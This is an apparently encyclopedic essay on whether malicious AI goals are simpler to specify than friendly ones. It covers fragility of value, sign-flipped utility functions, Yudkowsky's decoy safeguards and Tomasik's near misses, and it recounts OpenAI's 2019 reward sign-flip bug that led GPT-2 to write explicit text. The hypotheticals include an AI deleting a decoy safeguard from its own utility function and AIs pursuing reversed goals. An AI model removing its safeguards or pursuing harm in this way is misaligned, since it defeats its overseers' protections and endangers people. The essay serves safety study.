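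The motive is harder to identify when the victim refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. It may do so to make its next threat believable, or out of vengeance, which Macé and colleagues count as a kind of spite. People do seem to act out of vengeance, since in economic games they take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again, even though deterrence then gains them nothing. So an agent can plan and do terrible harm while knowing only what its victims want to avoid, but this is a counterexample to premise 2 only if the agent acts out of vengeance or some other malicious motive.

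### Seeking the signs of pain

An AI could also seek the outward signs of pain, such as screams, injuries or people's reports that they are suffering. Some animals may behave like this. Buhler doubts that a cat playing with a bird cares that the bird is suffering. A reader replied that sea lions bite the fins off a fish, play catch with it, and find another when it stops thrashing. The reader thought sea lions might be intelligent enough to know what they are doing. But an animal that wanted only the thrashing would behave the same way and harm the fish just as much.

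In ordinary humans, the outward signs of suffering are reliable enough that an AI whose only goal was to produce screams would at first act much like a sadist. The two would differ once the AI looked for easier methods, such as playing recorded screams through loudspeakers. An AI that counted injuries might anaesthetise its victims to keep them still, and one that counted reports of pain could pay people to write them. Any of these shortcuts would spare people a great deal of suffering, though some might still be killed. A designer could try to prevent them by counting only injuries to people who are awake and have had no painkillers. The AI would still not need to understand suffering, but only because the designer had used their own understanding to choose what it should count.

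An AI might not be able to rely on these signs at all with unfamiliar minds. A digital mind may have no body to injure, and may say whatever its developers have trained it to say. Tomasik imagines an artificial mind in which the signal from the emotional centre is reversed on its way to the centre that controls motivation, so that the mind acts as if it wants to suffer. An AI that tried to hurt this mind by giving it whatever it avoided would probably make it happier.

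An AI that wanted only screams would be more like a paperclip maximiser than a sadist, because hurting people would only be a means to its goal. This makes it a poor counterexample to premise 2, but a good reason not to take much comfort from the premise. Someone could build a machine that tortured humans without giving it any concept of suffering, and its victims would have little reason to care that it was not strictly malicious.

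### How a friendly AI could avoid the question

A friendly AI could avoid the question of sentience in some of the same ways. It could try to maximise *u*(*x*), using the same model of people's wishes that a spiteful AI would need. Tomasik regards preference utilitarianism as basically the Golden Rule. He would want others to satisfy his preferences rather than always make him happier, so he thinks the nicest way to treat others is to satisfy theirs.

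Someone who cares only about experience will find this unsatisfactory. *Choose pain-free utilitarianism*, a defence of preference utilitarianism, quotes Robert Wiblin as saying that he would not care about a being that wanted things but had no experiences, because nothing could affect its welfare. If he is right, a friendly AI that served every preference might give companies and thermostats resources that should have gone to people. It could also do serious harm, because Tomasik's artificial mind would appear to want to suffer and the AI would help it do so.

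Tomasik's answer is to give most weight to what the emotional centre registers, which makes feelings relevant again. Another answer is to serve the preferences that beings would have if they were wiser and knew more, but different ways of working these out may give very different results. Mistakes about what counts as a preference would often make a spiteful AI less harmful, but they might lead a friendly AI to cause the kind of harm it was built to prevent.

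A friendly AI could also leave the question of sentience to people, or to later reflection. Many people care about animal suffering, and some about the possible suffering of machines, so an AI that reliably served people's considered wishes would have to take up the question on their behalf. Its designers would not have to answer it first. Baumann describes indirect goals of this sort, such as caring about whatever one would care about after a century of reflection. In the meantime, designers could limit the AI's ability to model minds, which would also make it less likely to create people by predicting them.

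Yudkowsky was wary of such proposals. In *Nonperson Predicates*, he was open to better ideas than his one-sided tests, but said he would be a bit sceptical of any that avoided solving the mystery of consciousness. An AI with an indirect goal still has to act before the century is over. If it creates workers or detailed simulations in that time and they turn out to be sentient, nobody can undo what has happened to them. It could refuse to create anything that might be sentient, but then it would need at least a rough idea of which things might be.

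The claim that both kinds of AI must understand sentience is therefore too strong in both cases. A malicious AI needs the concept of suffering if it is sadistic, but if it is spiteful it needs only a model of what its victims want. A friendly AI can also start with a model of what people want, but because many of them want to prevent suffering, the AI or its overseers will eventually have to work out what can suffer.

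A spiteful AI could also need to know which beings can suffer if its victims care about suffering. If someone wants no animal to suffer, the AI can frustrate that wish only by making an animal suffer, so it has to find one that can. But it could ignore that wish and frustrate the person's many others. A friendly AI that ignored everyone's concern about suffering would be failing at its task. This difference somewhat supports the idea that a malicious AI is simpler to make.

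## The case that a malicious AI is simpler to specify

Incorrect lists understanding sentience as a task for both kinds of AI, then adds one item for malice and several for friendliness. Counting the items doesn't settle which AI is harder to specify, because one hard item can take more work than three easy ones. A capable AI could also learn how to hurt people, or how to keep them alive, whatever its goals were. The item that matters most for specifying a goal is "all human values", and Incorrect's argument works only if these values are much harder to specify than harm.

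The entry on *complexity of value* at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, defines it as the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program that produces them would be long. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints a million random digits usually has to contain most of them. If human values are more like the random digits, nobody can reduce them to a few simple rules. The entry also defines *fragility of value*, the thesis that losing even a small part of the rules that make up human values could lead to results most people would find unacceptable. It compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which does not reach someone 90 per cent similar to the friend.

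The phone number also illustrates why harm might be easier. A caller needs all ten digits to reach a friend, but can wake a stranger at night by dialing any number in use.

### Wishes and missing values

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner uses a wheelchair and can't go into a burning building to rescue their mother. The device doesn't understand English, so the owner gives it a photograph of the mother and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the owner had ruled out explosions, the mother might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. The owner wants her alive, but also unhurt, untraumatised and in touch with the people she knows, and would sacrifice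 the family dog for this but not another person. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky says the complexity of human values matters because it affects what designers would have to get an AI to want. He rejects the reading that an AI would find those values hard to understand or predict.

An owner who wanted the mother dead could specify that much more easily, by setting the device to favour outcomes in which her heart stops. The fire, the explosion and the fall would all satisfy that wish. But a harmful wish is short only if the person making it cares about little else. In Yudkowsky's story a flaming beam crushes the owner, so a murderer who hoped to survive would have to add their own survival to the wish. One who also wanted to spare the neighbours, keep the house and stay out of prison would soon have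 a long list of conditions too.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky gives examples of what might happen if an AI lacked just one human value. A mind without boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. A mind that valued good feelings but not the things they are about might feel that it had helped a friend or made a discovery without doing either. A mind that valued everything except subjective experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is not sure this is possible. He thinks there is more than one value whose loss alone would ruin the future, but not that this is true of every value.

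*On the fragility of values*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with a toy model. A friendly utility function *U* equals the lowest of a hundred scores, for values such as friendship, love and autonomy. The designers forget autonomy, so the AI maximises the lowest of the other 99 scores and leaves autonomy at zero, which makes *U* zero. An AI must raise every score to at least 10 to bring *U* up to 10, but it can bring *U* down to zero by reducing a single score to zero.

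Adding something to *U* by mistake is less dangerous. Suppose the AI maximises *U* + *W*, where *W* is an irrelevant quantity between 0 and 1. The AI can gain at most 1 from *W*, so it will never give up more than 1 of *U* to increase *W*.

One commenter doubted that a forgotten value would always end up at zero. The modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it, and autonomy might likewise survive because it helps people achieve other things. The post's author replied that only a few of the molecules possible in nature are mass-produced. Human autonomy would probably survive as a by-product only while the AI depended on what free people did for it.

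### The arithmetic of twenty conditions

Suppose a good outcome needs 20 conditions, such as people being alive, healthy and free, and an AI meets each of them with probability 0.9. If the conditions are independent, the chance that it meets all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. On average it misses two. To have an even chance of meeting all 20, it would need to meet each with probability 0.966.

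Someone who wants to do harm can choose one condition and build an AI to violate it. The project then succeeds as often as that one method works, say 90 per cent of the time. A malicious project might still be more likely to succeed than a friendly one even if every method of causing harm were unreliable. With 20 independent methods that each work one time in ten, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent.

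Human lives fit this pattern to some extent. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-best future, considers people whose lives go well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. Without that one problem, they would have some of the best lives anyone has today, but their wellbeing may be much closer to that of an ordinary life. Anyone who wanted to harm a fortunate person would need to cause only one such problem.

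Forethought models the value of the future as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores only about 0.48. Good futures can therefore be rare even if every factor can be partly satisfied.

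Both calculations assume independence, meaning that meeting one condition doesn't change the chance of meeting the others. This is a strong assumption about an AI whose goals all come from the same design process. Suppose the process has an 80 per cent chance of giving the AI a roughly correct idea of what people value. If it does, the AI meets each condition with probability 0.99, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.54. The AI still has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each condition overall, but its chance of meeting all 20 is now about 65 per cent instead of 12. That chance would be 90 per cent if the conditions were all met or missed together, and could be as low as zero if they competed, as safety and freedom sometimes do.

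The calculation also assumes that designers can't correct their mistakes. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* argued that fragility comes from how designers give an AI its values, not from the values themselves. Someone who writes down a 12-digit number from memory will probably make a mistake, but they probably won't if they write each digit as they hear it and can ask for corrections. In the 20-condition example, a check that found and fixed nine out of ten errors would raise the probability of meeting each condition to 99 per cent, and of meeting all of them to 82 per cent. But people can correct an AI only if they notice the error and are still able to act. For example, the Outcome Pump had a button for regretted wishes, but the beam fell on the pump's owner before they could press it.

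Training may also be more likely to get an AI's values slightly wrong than to leave one out. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) compares an AI without boredom to a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but an image generator trained on many faces almost never does. It is more likely to get every feature slightly wrong. AI Impacts argues that slight errors in an AI's values might be tolerable. People's values differ too, and a future controlled by an AI whose values fall within the human range might be no worse than one controlled by somebody else. *Formalizing the fragility of values* also accepts that small changes to a description of human values usually have small effects.

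This is a good reason to doubt the 12 per cent, at least for trained systems that learn human concepts well. But a system that draws convincing faces might produce something inhuman if it searched for the most face-like image possible. Fragility is mainly a worry about AIs that pursue their goals to such extremes.

### Failed friendliness is not malice

Even if the 12 per cent were right, it would show only that good outcomes are rare. In the other 88 per cent of cases the AI misses at least one condition, but missing a condition does not give it a goal of hurting anyone. The failures in *Value is Fragile* are dull ones, such as an endlessly repeated experience or a universe full of paperclips. The Outcome Pump kills the mother because her survival is not part of its goal.

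The model with a hundred scores doesn't distinguish an AI that leaves out autonomy from one that sets out to destroy it, because both bring *U* down to zero, its minimum. A world of tortured people would get the same score as a world with no people in it. Putting a minus sign in front of a friendly AI's goal, a small change that *Formalizing the fragility of values* mentions, would produce real malice. But designers would first need a full description of human values, so this is not a simple way to specify malice.

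The better argument for premise 5 is that harm itself has a short description. *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk*, a post about the risk of suffering on a vast scale, observes that many people who value a complex mixture of things, such as friendship, meaning, love and beauty, still think that suffering is fairly simple and that extreme pain is extremely bad. The post also suggests that people disagree more about what is most valuable than about what is bad. A designer trying to make people's lives as good as possible would have to take sides in these disagreements, whereas one trying to hurt them could just use pain.

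*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) gives the example of the ancient Greeks building their own values into machines that controlled the future. The result would seem tragic now, because it would have left no room for moral progress such as the prohibition of slavery. This suggests that a friendly AI also has to allow for values to improve. A malicious AI doesn't, because ancient Greek methods of torture would still work.

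The post on suffering also argues that complex values probably take more energy to realise than suffering does. This concerns computational complexity, the amount of work a computation takes, rather than the length of its description. A short program, for example, can calculate digits of pi for centuries. The difference in energy therefore affects how much suffering an AI could produce with its resources, but has little bearing on how hard the goal would be to specify.

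### Choosing what to compare

Incorrect compared a friendly AI that knows all human values with a malicious one that has some means of torture. The friendly AI has to look after everyone in every respect, while the malicious one could succeed by hurting one person. But the malicious AI can be the harder one to specify if the targets are different. An obedient tool might only have to translate documents, do nothing else and stop when told to, whereas a universal tormentor would have to find everyone, keep them alive and conscious, prevent rescue and go on doing this indefinitely. If the tool has to meet three conditions and the tormentor 20, and each is met independently with probability 0.9, the tool has a 73 per cent chance of success and the tormentor 12 per cent.

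Such a tool is not fully friendly, because it does not promote what people value beyond its one task, but it might be all that some developers want. The commenter who used the phone-number example complained that "unfriendly" can mean either dangerous or merely unable to make the world much more fun. An AI could be safe with a much smaller grasp of ethics than it would need to run a good society.

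Friendliness can also be harder to specify than Incorrect suggested. A Forethought essay describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with very little suffering among animals or machines. This future might still miss most of the possible value, for instance by staying small when a much larger civilisation could have flourished. The essay calls a future "mostly great" only if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. An AI that brought about the common-sense utopia could fail this test, but most people would surely call it friendly.

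### Whether the values that matter are simple

Some critics of the complexity thesis think designers could ignore most human values. A friendly AI would not need human tastes in music, and it would be more dangerous if it had our paranoia, ambition or tribal loyalty. The morally relevant part of human values could be fairly simple even if the whole is very complex. Moral philosophers have, after all, long looked for a few principles behind our moral judgments.

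A related criticism is that many apparent values are only habits, which people would give up if they thought about them long enough. For example, people sometimes wish they didn't get bored so easily. Defenders of the complexity thesis reply that most people would want to keep their sympathy for others and their enjoyment of variety. They also argue that seemingly simple theories leave many choices open. A utilitarian has to decide whether to maximise total or average happiness, whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, and whether a program becomes happier when it stores a larger number in memory. A different answer to any of these questions could greatly change what a utilitarian should do.

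If happiness and suffering were all that mattered, the case for premise 5 would be much weaker. A friendly AI would maximise happiness minus suffering and a sadistic one would do the reverse, so their goals would be about equally simple. The designers of either AI would also have to decide what the larger number in memory meant. A malicious AI is much simpler to specify only if what is good for people is more complicated than what is bad for them.

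A small moral core seems most likely to be enough for an AI with limited tasks. Relying on one is riskier for an AI that controls the future, because its designers can't predict which values they will need to judge its plans. For example, the Outcome Pump's owner did not foresee that a request for a rescue would need to rule out gas explosions.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom suggest an indirect goal, which is to serve the values people would have if they were wiser. Designers could specify such a goal briefly even if the values themselves would take long to describe. But they would still have to say whose values to use and what counts as wiser.

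Indifferent goals are the easiest to specify of those compared here. Muehlhauser and Bostrom give the examples of calculating decimals of pi and making as many paperclips as possible. Training a neural network to pursue exactly the paperclip goal might be hard, but almost any goal that leaves people out is indifferent, so designers can produce an indifferent AI unintentionally. Limited malice comes next, because its designer has to specify a victim and a harm but can ignore nearly everything else that people value. Full friendliness is the hardest of the three. Where an AI with the goal of making everyone suffer as much as possible ranks is less clear, since it might require almost as much knowledge of people as a friendly one.

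## The case that a fully malicious AI is as hard as a friendly one

A malicious AI that only wants people to be in pain can ignore most of what they value. A fully malicious one would want the worst outcome by every human standard, so it would also want friends betrayed, discoveries lost and cruelty rewarded. Let *V* be the true utility function of humanity, assuming there is a single coherent one. A friendly AI would maximise *V*, and a fully malicious AI would minimise it, which is the same as maximising −*V*. A short proof shows that these two goals are about equally hard to specify.

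### Negating a utility function

Suppose someone has written the shortest possible program that takes a description of an outcome and returns its value under *V*. To get −*V*, they only have to add an instruction that multiplies the result by −1. If *K* is the length of the shortest program for a function and *c* is the length of the added instruction, then

*K*(−*V*) ≤ *K*(*V*) + *c*.

The same instruction turns a program for −*V* back into one for *V*, so *K*(*V*) ≤ *K*(−*V*) + *c* as well. The two lengths therefore differ by at most *c*:

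|*K*(*V*) − *K*(−*V*)| ≤ *c*.

The constant depends on the programming language but not on *V*. If the shortest program for *V* is ten million bits long and the negation instruction is fifty bits long, the shortest program for −*V* is between 9,999,950 and 10,000,050 bits long. So if the complexity of human values makes full friendliness hard to specify, it makes full malice just as hard to specify.

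The proof covers only the length of the description. It doesn't show that the two goals are equally easy to achieve, and destroying things is often easier than building them. It also doesn't show that developers could train the two AIs equally easily, though there is a rough parallel in training on human ratings, where a developer needs the same ratings for either AI and can reverse them for the malicious one.

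### How much of *V* a tormentor needs

The proof compares complete rankings. A program for −*V* ranks every possible outcome, including the pleasant and mildly disappointing ones. A malicious AI with enough power would have little use for most of that ranking, because it would aim for the worst outcomes.

Suppose *V* = *G* − *S*, where *S* is the total amount of suffering and *G* is everything else that matters to people, and *G* can never fall below zero. An AI that minimised *V* would make *S* as large as possible and devote no resources to *G*, and so would an AI that only maximised *S*. If *G* takes 9.99 million bits to describe and *S* takes 10,000, the second AI's goal is about a thousandth as long as the first's, but both AIs would treat their victims the same way.

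Brian Tomasik gives a real example of this in an essay about near misses on his website, Reducing Suffering. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible after subtracting suffering, while strict negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. They disagree about the best future, since an empty universe would satisfy a negative utilitarian, but they agree that the worst is a universe with as much suffering as it can hold.

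Whether *V* as a whole works like this depends on what people think is worst. *G* could fall below zero if betrayal or humiliation is bad apart from how it feels. An AI that maximised suffering might then fill the universe with very simple minds in pain, while an AI that maximised −*V* might prefer fewer victims who had families and hopes it could destroy. Only the second AI would need detailed knowledge of what people value. But the first AI's universe would still be far worse than an empty one, and most people would call that AI malicious whether or not it had found the exact minimum of *V*.

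The proof therefore refutes premise 3, that a malicious AI needs only an understanding of sentience and a means of torture, but only for an AI whose goal is exactly the worst outcome by human standards. Incorrect's malicious AI only had to torture sentient beings, and the proof does not show that this goal is hard to specify.

### Keeping an AI away from the worst outcome

Writing −*V* from scratch takes as much work as writing *V*, but anyone who already has *V* can get −*V* by changing one sign. People who specified human values would therefore have done nearly all the work of specifying the opposite.

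Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, treats this as a reason for caution. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of a fate worse than death, which he defines as any outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. His principle is that an AI's design should be far from any design that poses such a risk. Two designs are close if a single simple error could turn one into the other. An AI that holds an exact description of *V* is close to one that minimises *V*, so the design breaks the principle unless its makers are absolutely sure that the AI will maximise *V* instead. An extortionist could also use the minimum of *V* to choose the most effective threat.

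Yudkowsky does not ask for the same distance from ordinary catastrophes. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close in design to one that gets −34, and engineers just try to prevent the error. He thinks this is plausibly the best anyone can do about human extinction, because an AI powerful enough to save the world is bound to be close in design to one that destroys it. For most simple goals, an AI that pursued them hard enough would kill everyone. Far fewer goals would lead to a fate worse than death, because the AI has to single out a particular kind of very bad outcome. Designers can therefore keep their AI's design well away from any that would cause this, and Yudkowsky thinks the outcome is so bad that even a tiny probability of it is worth reducing.

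#### Decoys

An obvious precaution is to give the AI a different worst possible outcome. Let *U* = *V* + *W*, where *W* assigns an enormous penalty to any piece of paper with a certain long number on it. Yudkowsky's number is a cryptographic hash of the word "Nopenopenope", plus 17, which nobody would write down by chance. Suppose that a unit of resources can either torture someone, lowering *V* by 1, or print a sheet of this paper, lowering *W* by 1,000. An AI that maximises *U* will do neither. If a cosmic ray flips the sign of *U*, the AI will try to minimise *U* by covering the universe with this paper, which would be no worse than a universe full of paperclips. An extortionist would also do better to threaten the AI with paper than with torture, just as Bob threatened Alice with a platinum sphere.

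Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because the AI would remove the decoy. An AI normally has a good reason to preserve its utility function, since a successor with different goals would do less to achieve its present ones. But the only thing that could cause anyone to print the number is its appearance in the AI's utility function. The AI can therefore best keep the number from being printed by building a successor whose utility function is *V* alone, without the decoy's protection.

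He then suggests a better decoy, an event that nobody cares about but that would happen at least once anyway in the history of the universe. Deleting *W* would not prevent it, so the AI would have a reason to keep *W*. The designers would still have to choose an event that is easy to prevent and set a penalty moderate enough that the AI spent only a little effort on it. Otherwise, the AI would neglect *V* to guard against something trivial.

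Anirandis, a LessWrong user who wrote about the problem in 2020, pointed out that the decoy works only if the error reverses the whole of *U*. If the error reverses *V* alone, the AI maximises −*V* + *W*, so it will torture people and avoid printing the paper.

An idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, which Anirandis quotes, handles this better. Let *Q* be a score between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and let *X* be some trivial feature that the AI can easily set to 1 or −1. The AI's goal is to maximise *XQ*. Normally, it sets *X* to 1 and makes *Q* as high as possible. If an error makes it minimise *XQ*, it sets *X* to −1 and still makes *Q* as high as possible, because the lowest product it can get is −1. Reversing the sign of *Q* alone also does no harm, since the AI can choose the other value of *X* to compensate. But Armstrong's product doesn't protect against mistakes inside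 the score. If someone reads the scale backwards and replaces *Q* with 1 − *Q*, the AI will set *X* to 1 and aim for the worst world it can make.

#### Leaving *V* out

Yudkowsky prefers never to write down complete human values for an early AI, especially the parts about things people dislike more than death. He has in mind an AI that carries out limited tasks and avoids affecting the world in ways its operators have not approved. Because it avoids side effects in general, it needs no description of the terrible ones. Reversing its goal might still lead it to destroy the world, but it would not have the information to work out what people would find worse. The same reasoning counts against asking an early AI to learn all human values, because instructions that are enough to identify *V* are also enough to identify its minimum.

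Some AIs might have to learn from examples that people have labelled good or bad. Yudkowsky suggests giving death and everything worse than death the same label. If the AI's goal were then reversed, it would seek whatever was labelled "bad", but a dead population would meet that goal as well as a tortured one, and killing people would usually take fewer resources than torturing them. Yudkowsky warns that a simple error might still somehow lead such an AI to the true *V*, but he thinks the AI would be considerably further from a hyperexistential catastrophe.

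These remedies have drawbacks even if nothing goes wrong. An AI that regards death and torture as equally bad will put no more effort into preventing torture than death, and if it can't save someone, it has no reason to prefer that they die quickly. An AI without *V* also can't be fully friendly, since it does not aim at most of what people value. Yudkowsky's principle therefore implies that the safest early AI is something like the obedient tool that only translates documents, and that the fully friendly AI Incorrect had in mind is the design closest to a fully malicious one.

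It may also be hard to keep an AI from learning what people dread, because people have written a great deal about it and a system that learns from human writing will be exposed to it. An AI can know what people dread without trying to bring it about, but the principle is about how small an error could make it try.

### Near misses

Tomasik builds on Yudkowsky's principle. He uses "near miss" to mean an attempt to give an AI human values that narrowly fails and leads to disaster. In ordinary safety work, the term means an accident that nearly happened.

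In Tomasik's simplest example, SignFlip, an AI has a perfect representation of *V*, its makers tell it to maximise *V*, and a cosmic ray reverses the sign. The AI spreads through every galaxy it can reach and fills them with torment. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays, and independent teams could each specify the utility function to catch human mistakes. But people do make sign errors. In 2016 the staff of John Podesta, chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked whether an email warning him about hackers was genuine. A campaign aide, Charles Delavan, replied that it was "a legitimate email", and later said that he had meant to type "illegitimate". The hackers who had sent the email got into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish, Tomasik observes, would have done no harm.

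In his other example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it creates suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The goal is not reversed as it is in SignFlip, so the AI would not be optimising for suffering and would produce far less of it for a given amount of resources. Nor would the AI be malicious, since it would be trying to make everyone happy. It would cause more misery than a paperclip maximiser only because its goal involved minds at all. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses when it does harm to maximise a proxy for what we care about, as schools may do with test scores. The AI's idea of happiness in MisconfiguredMinds is such a proxy.

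People also cause near misses without AI. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free, and an article that Tomasik cites describes organisations that order birds in bulk for this purpose. Hunters wait for the release, catch the birds and sell them again. This trapping for release happens only because people care about the birds.

#### A one-in-a-million threshold

The most striking argument in Tomasik's essay is that it could be harmful to oppose suffering. Suppose the future will contain, by default, a millionth (10⁻⁶) of the suffering that it would be possible to create. Set the maximum at 1, so that the default is 0.000001. If an AI opposes suffering and everything goes well, it can reduce this to 0 at best. If there is a probability *p* that its goal gets reversed, it will produce the maximum instead, so the expected suffering is

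*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

Giving the AI this goal therefore increases expected suffering whenever *p* is greater than one in a million.

The result depends on suffering being rare compared with how much is possible. Paperclips are also rare, but someone who wants more of them would lose little if the AI's goal were reversed. An AI that destroyed paperclips would remove only the few that would otherwise have existed, whereas one that made them could produce astronomical numbers. Someone who wants less of a rare thing, such as suffering, could gain very little from success and lose far more from a reversal.

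The figure of a millionth is an illustration, and the threshold depends on it. If the default future contained one per cent of the possible suffering, the chance of a reversal would have to exceed one in a hundred to outweigh the benefit. If the AI could prevent only half of the default suffering, the threshold would be half as high. The calculation also assumes that an AI without this goal would have no chance of producing the maximum. That would be false if its makers gave it classical utilitarian values, because the worst outcome under those values is the same.

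Tomasik concludes from this that the safest goal in SignFlip would be "positive utilitarianism", which counts only happiness. If an error reversed it, the AI would only try to prevent happiness, and an empty universe would satisfy that goal. But in MisconfiguredMinds, positive utilitarians would fill the universe with defective minds, while negative utilitarians would never have asked for those minds. The safest values therefore depend on which mistake the designers make.

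#### Risk and effort

Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve. A government collects no tax revenue at a rate of zero, and supposedly none at 100 per cent, since nobody would bother to earn, so revenue peaks somewhere in between. Likewise, if nobody worked on giving AI human values, the result would be something like a paperclip maximiser, with almost no risk of a near miss. Perfect work would also bring the risk to zero, so the risk is highest somewhere in between.

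As a rough illustration, let *e* be the amount of effort on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI ends up aimed at human values with probability *e*, and that some disastrous mistake then remains with probability 1 − *e*. The chance of a near miss is *e*(1 − *e*), which is 9 per cent at *e* = 0.1, 25 per cent at 0.5 and 9 per cent at 0.9. More effort raises this chance up to the halfway point and lowers it after that. The real curve might peak anywhere, and nobody knows whether current effort is below or above the peak.

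An older forum post, *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, made a similar case. It compared designing a friendly AI to crossing a minefield with a detector that works by hitting the ground. In one example, an AI that truly loved humanity decided that people needed putting down like a sick old dog, and released a virus that made them blissfully happy until they died. One commenter summarized the argument as saying that human error makes it almost certain we will build a bad AI, either a random one or a monstrous near-copy of a friendly one. Another objected that we are not reliable enough to get that close, and are far more likely to build an AI that just kills us. If so, we are on the left of Tomasik's curve, where the risk of a near miss is low but rises as people get better at specifying human values.

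The curve shows only the suffering that comes from near misses, and Tomasik doubts that near misses are clearly worse overall. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have absorbed enough human values to avoid the worst agonies, such as torture. A paperclip maximiser would lack those values, and might simulate creatures in unbearable pain if the computations were useful. A near miss might also leave an AI with such a distorted idea of sentience that it created far fewer sentient beings than a friendly AI would. Anyone who values happiness also has a strong reason to want work on friendly AI to continue despite the risk. Tomasik suspects that SignFlip and cases like it could be bad enough to outweigh these considerations even if they are very unlikely, but he says he does not know enough to have a firm opinion. He thinks research on avoiding near misses would achieve more than speeding up or slowing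 down alignment work in general.

### The sign error at OpenAI

In 2019, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the goal of a real AI system. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes how they trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a particular style, such as a positive tone. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations at a time. The researchers used these choices to train a second model to predict how much people would like a given text, and then trained GPT-2 to write text that the second model scored highly.

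A model that cared only about this score would soon produce incoherent text that happened to score well. The researchers therefore added a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language. For a prompt *x* and a continuation *y*, the full reward was

*R* = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log [*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*)].

Here *r* is the predicted human rating, *π* is the probability the model being trained gives to the continuation, *ρ* is the probability the original model gave to it, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is large if the model being trained often writes things the original would almost never write.

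While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually produce incoherent text, which makes sense if the flip applied to the whole of *R*. The rating would become −*r*, but the penalty would also become a bonus for drifting away from ordinary language. The same bug, however, flipped the sign of the KL penalty as well, so that it went back to being a penalty. The model was left maximising

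−*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log [*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*)],

which rewards fluent text that people dislike as much as possible.

A made-up example shows why the extra flip mattered. Suppose *β* is 0.1, an offensive but fluent continuation has a rating of −3 and a log ratio of 1, and a string of gibberish has a rating of 0 and a log ratio of 50. If the whole reward is reversed, the offensive text scores 3 + 0.1 = 3.1 and the gibberish scores 0 + 5 = 5, so the model learns to write gibberish. Restoring the penalty changes the scores to 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 for the offensive text and 0 − 5 = −5 for the gibberish, so the model learns to write offensive text.

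The researchers had told the labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write only such text, even when continuing an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers stop a production line when they see a problem, so that any labeller could halt the training.

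GPT-2 was not malicious, since it had no goals concerning anybody's welfare, but the bug is a small example of the proof about *V* and −*V*. Nobody at OpenAI had to work out how to make a model as offensive as possible, because reversing the objective meant to make it inoffensive was enough. The output was the worst only by the labellers' standards. A language model could write much worse things than explicit text, but explicit text had the lowest ratings, so the reversed model produced it. The explicit text was an accidental decoy, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's idea that designers can limit the damage from a reversal by choosing what goes at the bottom of the scale.

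### The dispute over the bug

In 2020 Anirandis asked on LessWrong whether the bug meant that a hyperexistential catastrophe was a realistic possibility. One person replied that the probability was near zero, because reversing an AI's goal leads to the worst outcome only if the AI already had a correct description of human values. Without one, a reversed AI would use people as fuel or building material. For the worst outcome, everything about the system except the bug would have to be nearly perfect, and GPT-2 was nowhere near that. If someone reversed the reward of a successor that wrote computer programs, it would write useless ones.

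Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a different reason for optimism. If an AI started to behave like this, its developers would turn it off, as OpenAI did, and it would not learn fast enough to stop them. He gave less than a one-in-a-million chance that an AI trained from scratch on the opposite of the intended goal would kill everyone before anyone noticed. He thought it would most likely fail to learn anything, as had happened many times when he made the same mistake. He would have given a lower number, but he was wary of very small probabilities. He thought the bug could be dangerous if developers inserted a literal, programmed goal into an AI that was already very capable, but he seriously doubted that AI would develop that way. If it did, he thought people should worry about whether they could specify the goal at all.

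Before reading Shah's argument, Anirandis would have put the probability at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. The argument lowered that estimate by about a factor of ten, which still seemed to Anirandis far too high for something so terrible. Another commenter thought even one in a million was too high, and had a more concrete reason for not estimating lower. The error had already happened once, at a major company, where an extra hour spent checking the code might have prevented it. The commenter expected greater care in future to reduce the probability by only a factor of ten or so.

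Shah agreed that a sign error would probably happen again, but did not expect it to have much effect on the world. He also thought that a campaign about sign errors would do more harm than good even if the risk were 1 in 30,000, because it would make machine learning researchers more likely to dismiss concerns about AI as crazy. So the disagreement was mainly about whether programmers would notice a sign error in time and how much harm would come from trying to make them more careful, and less about how often they make such errors.

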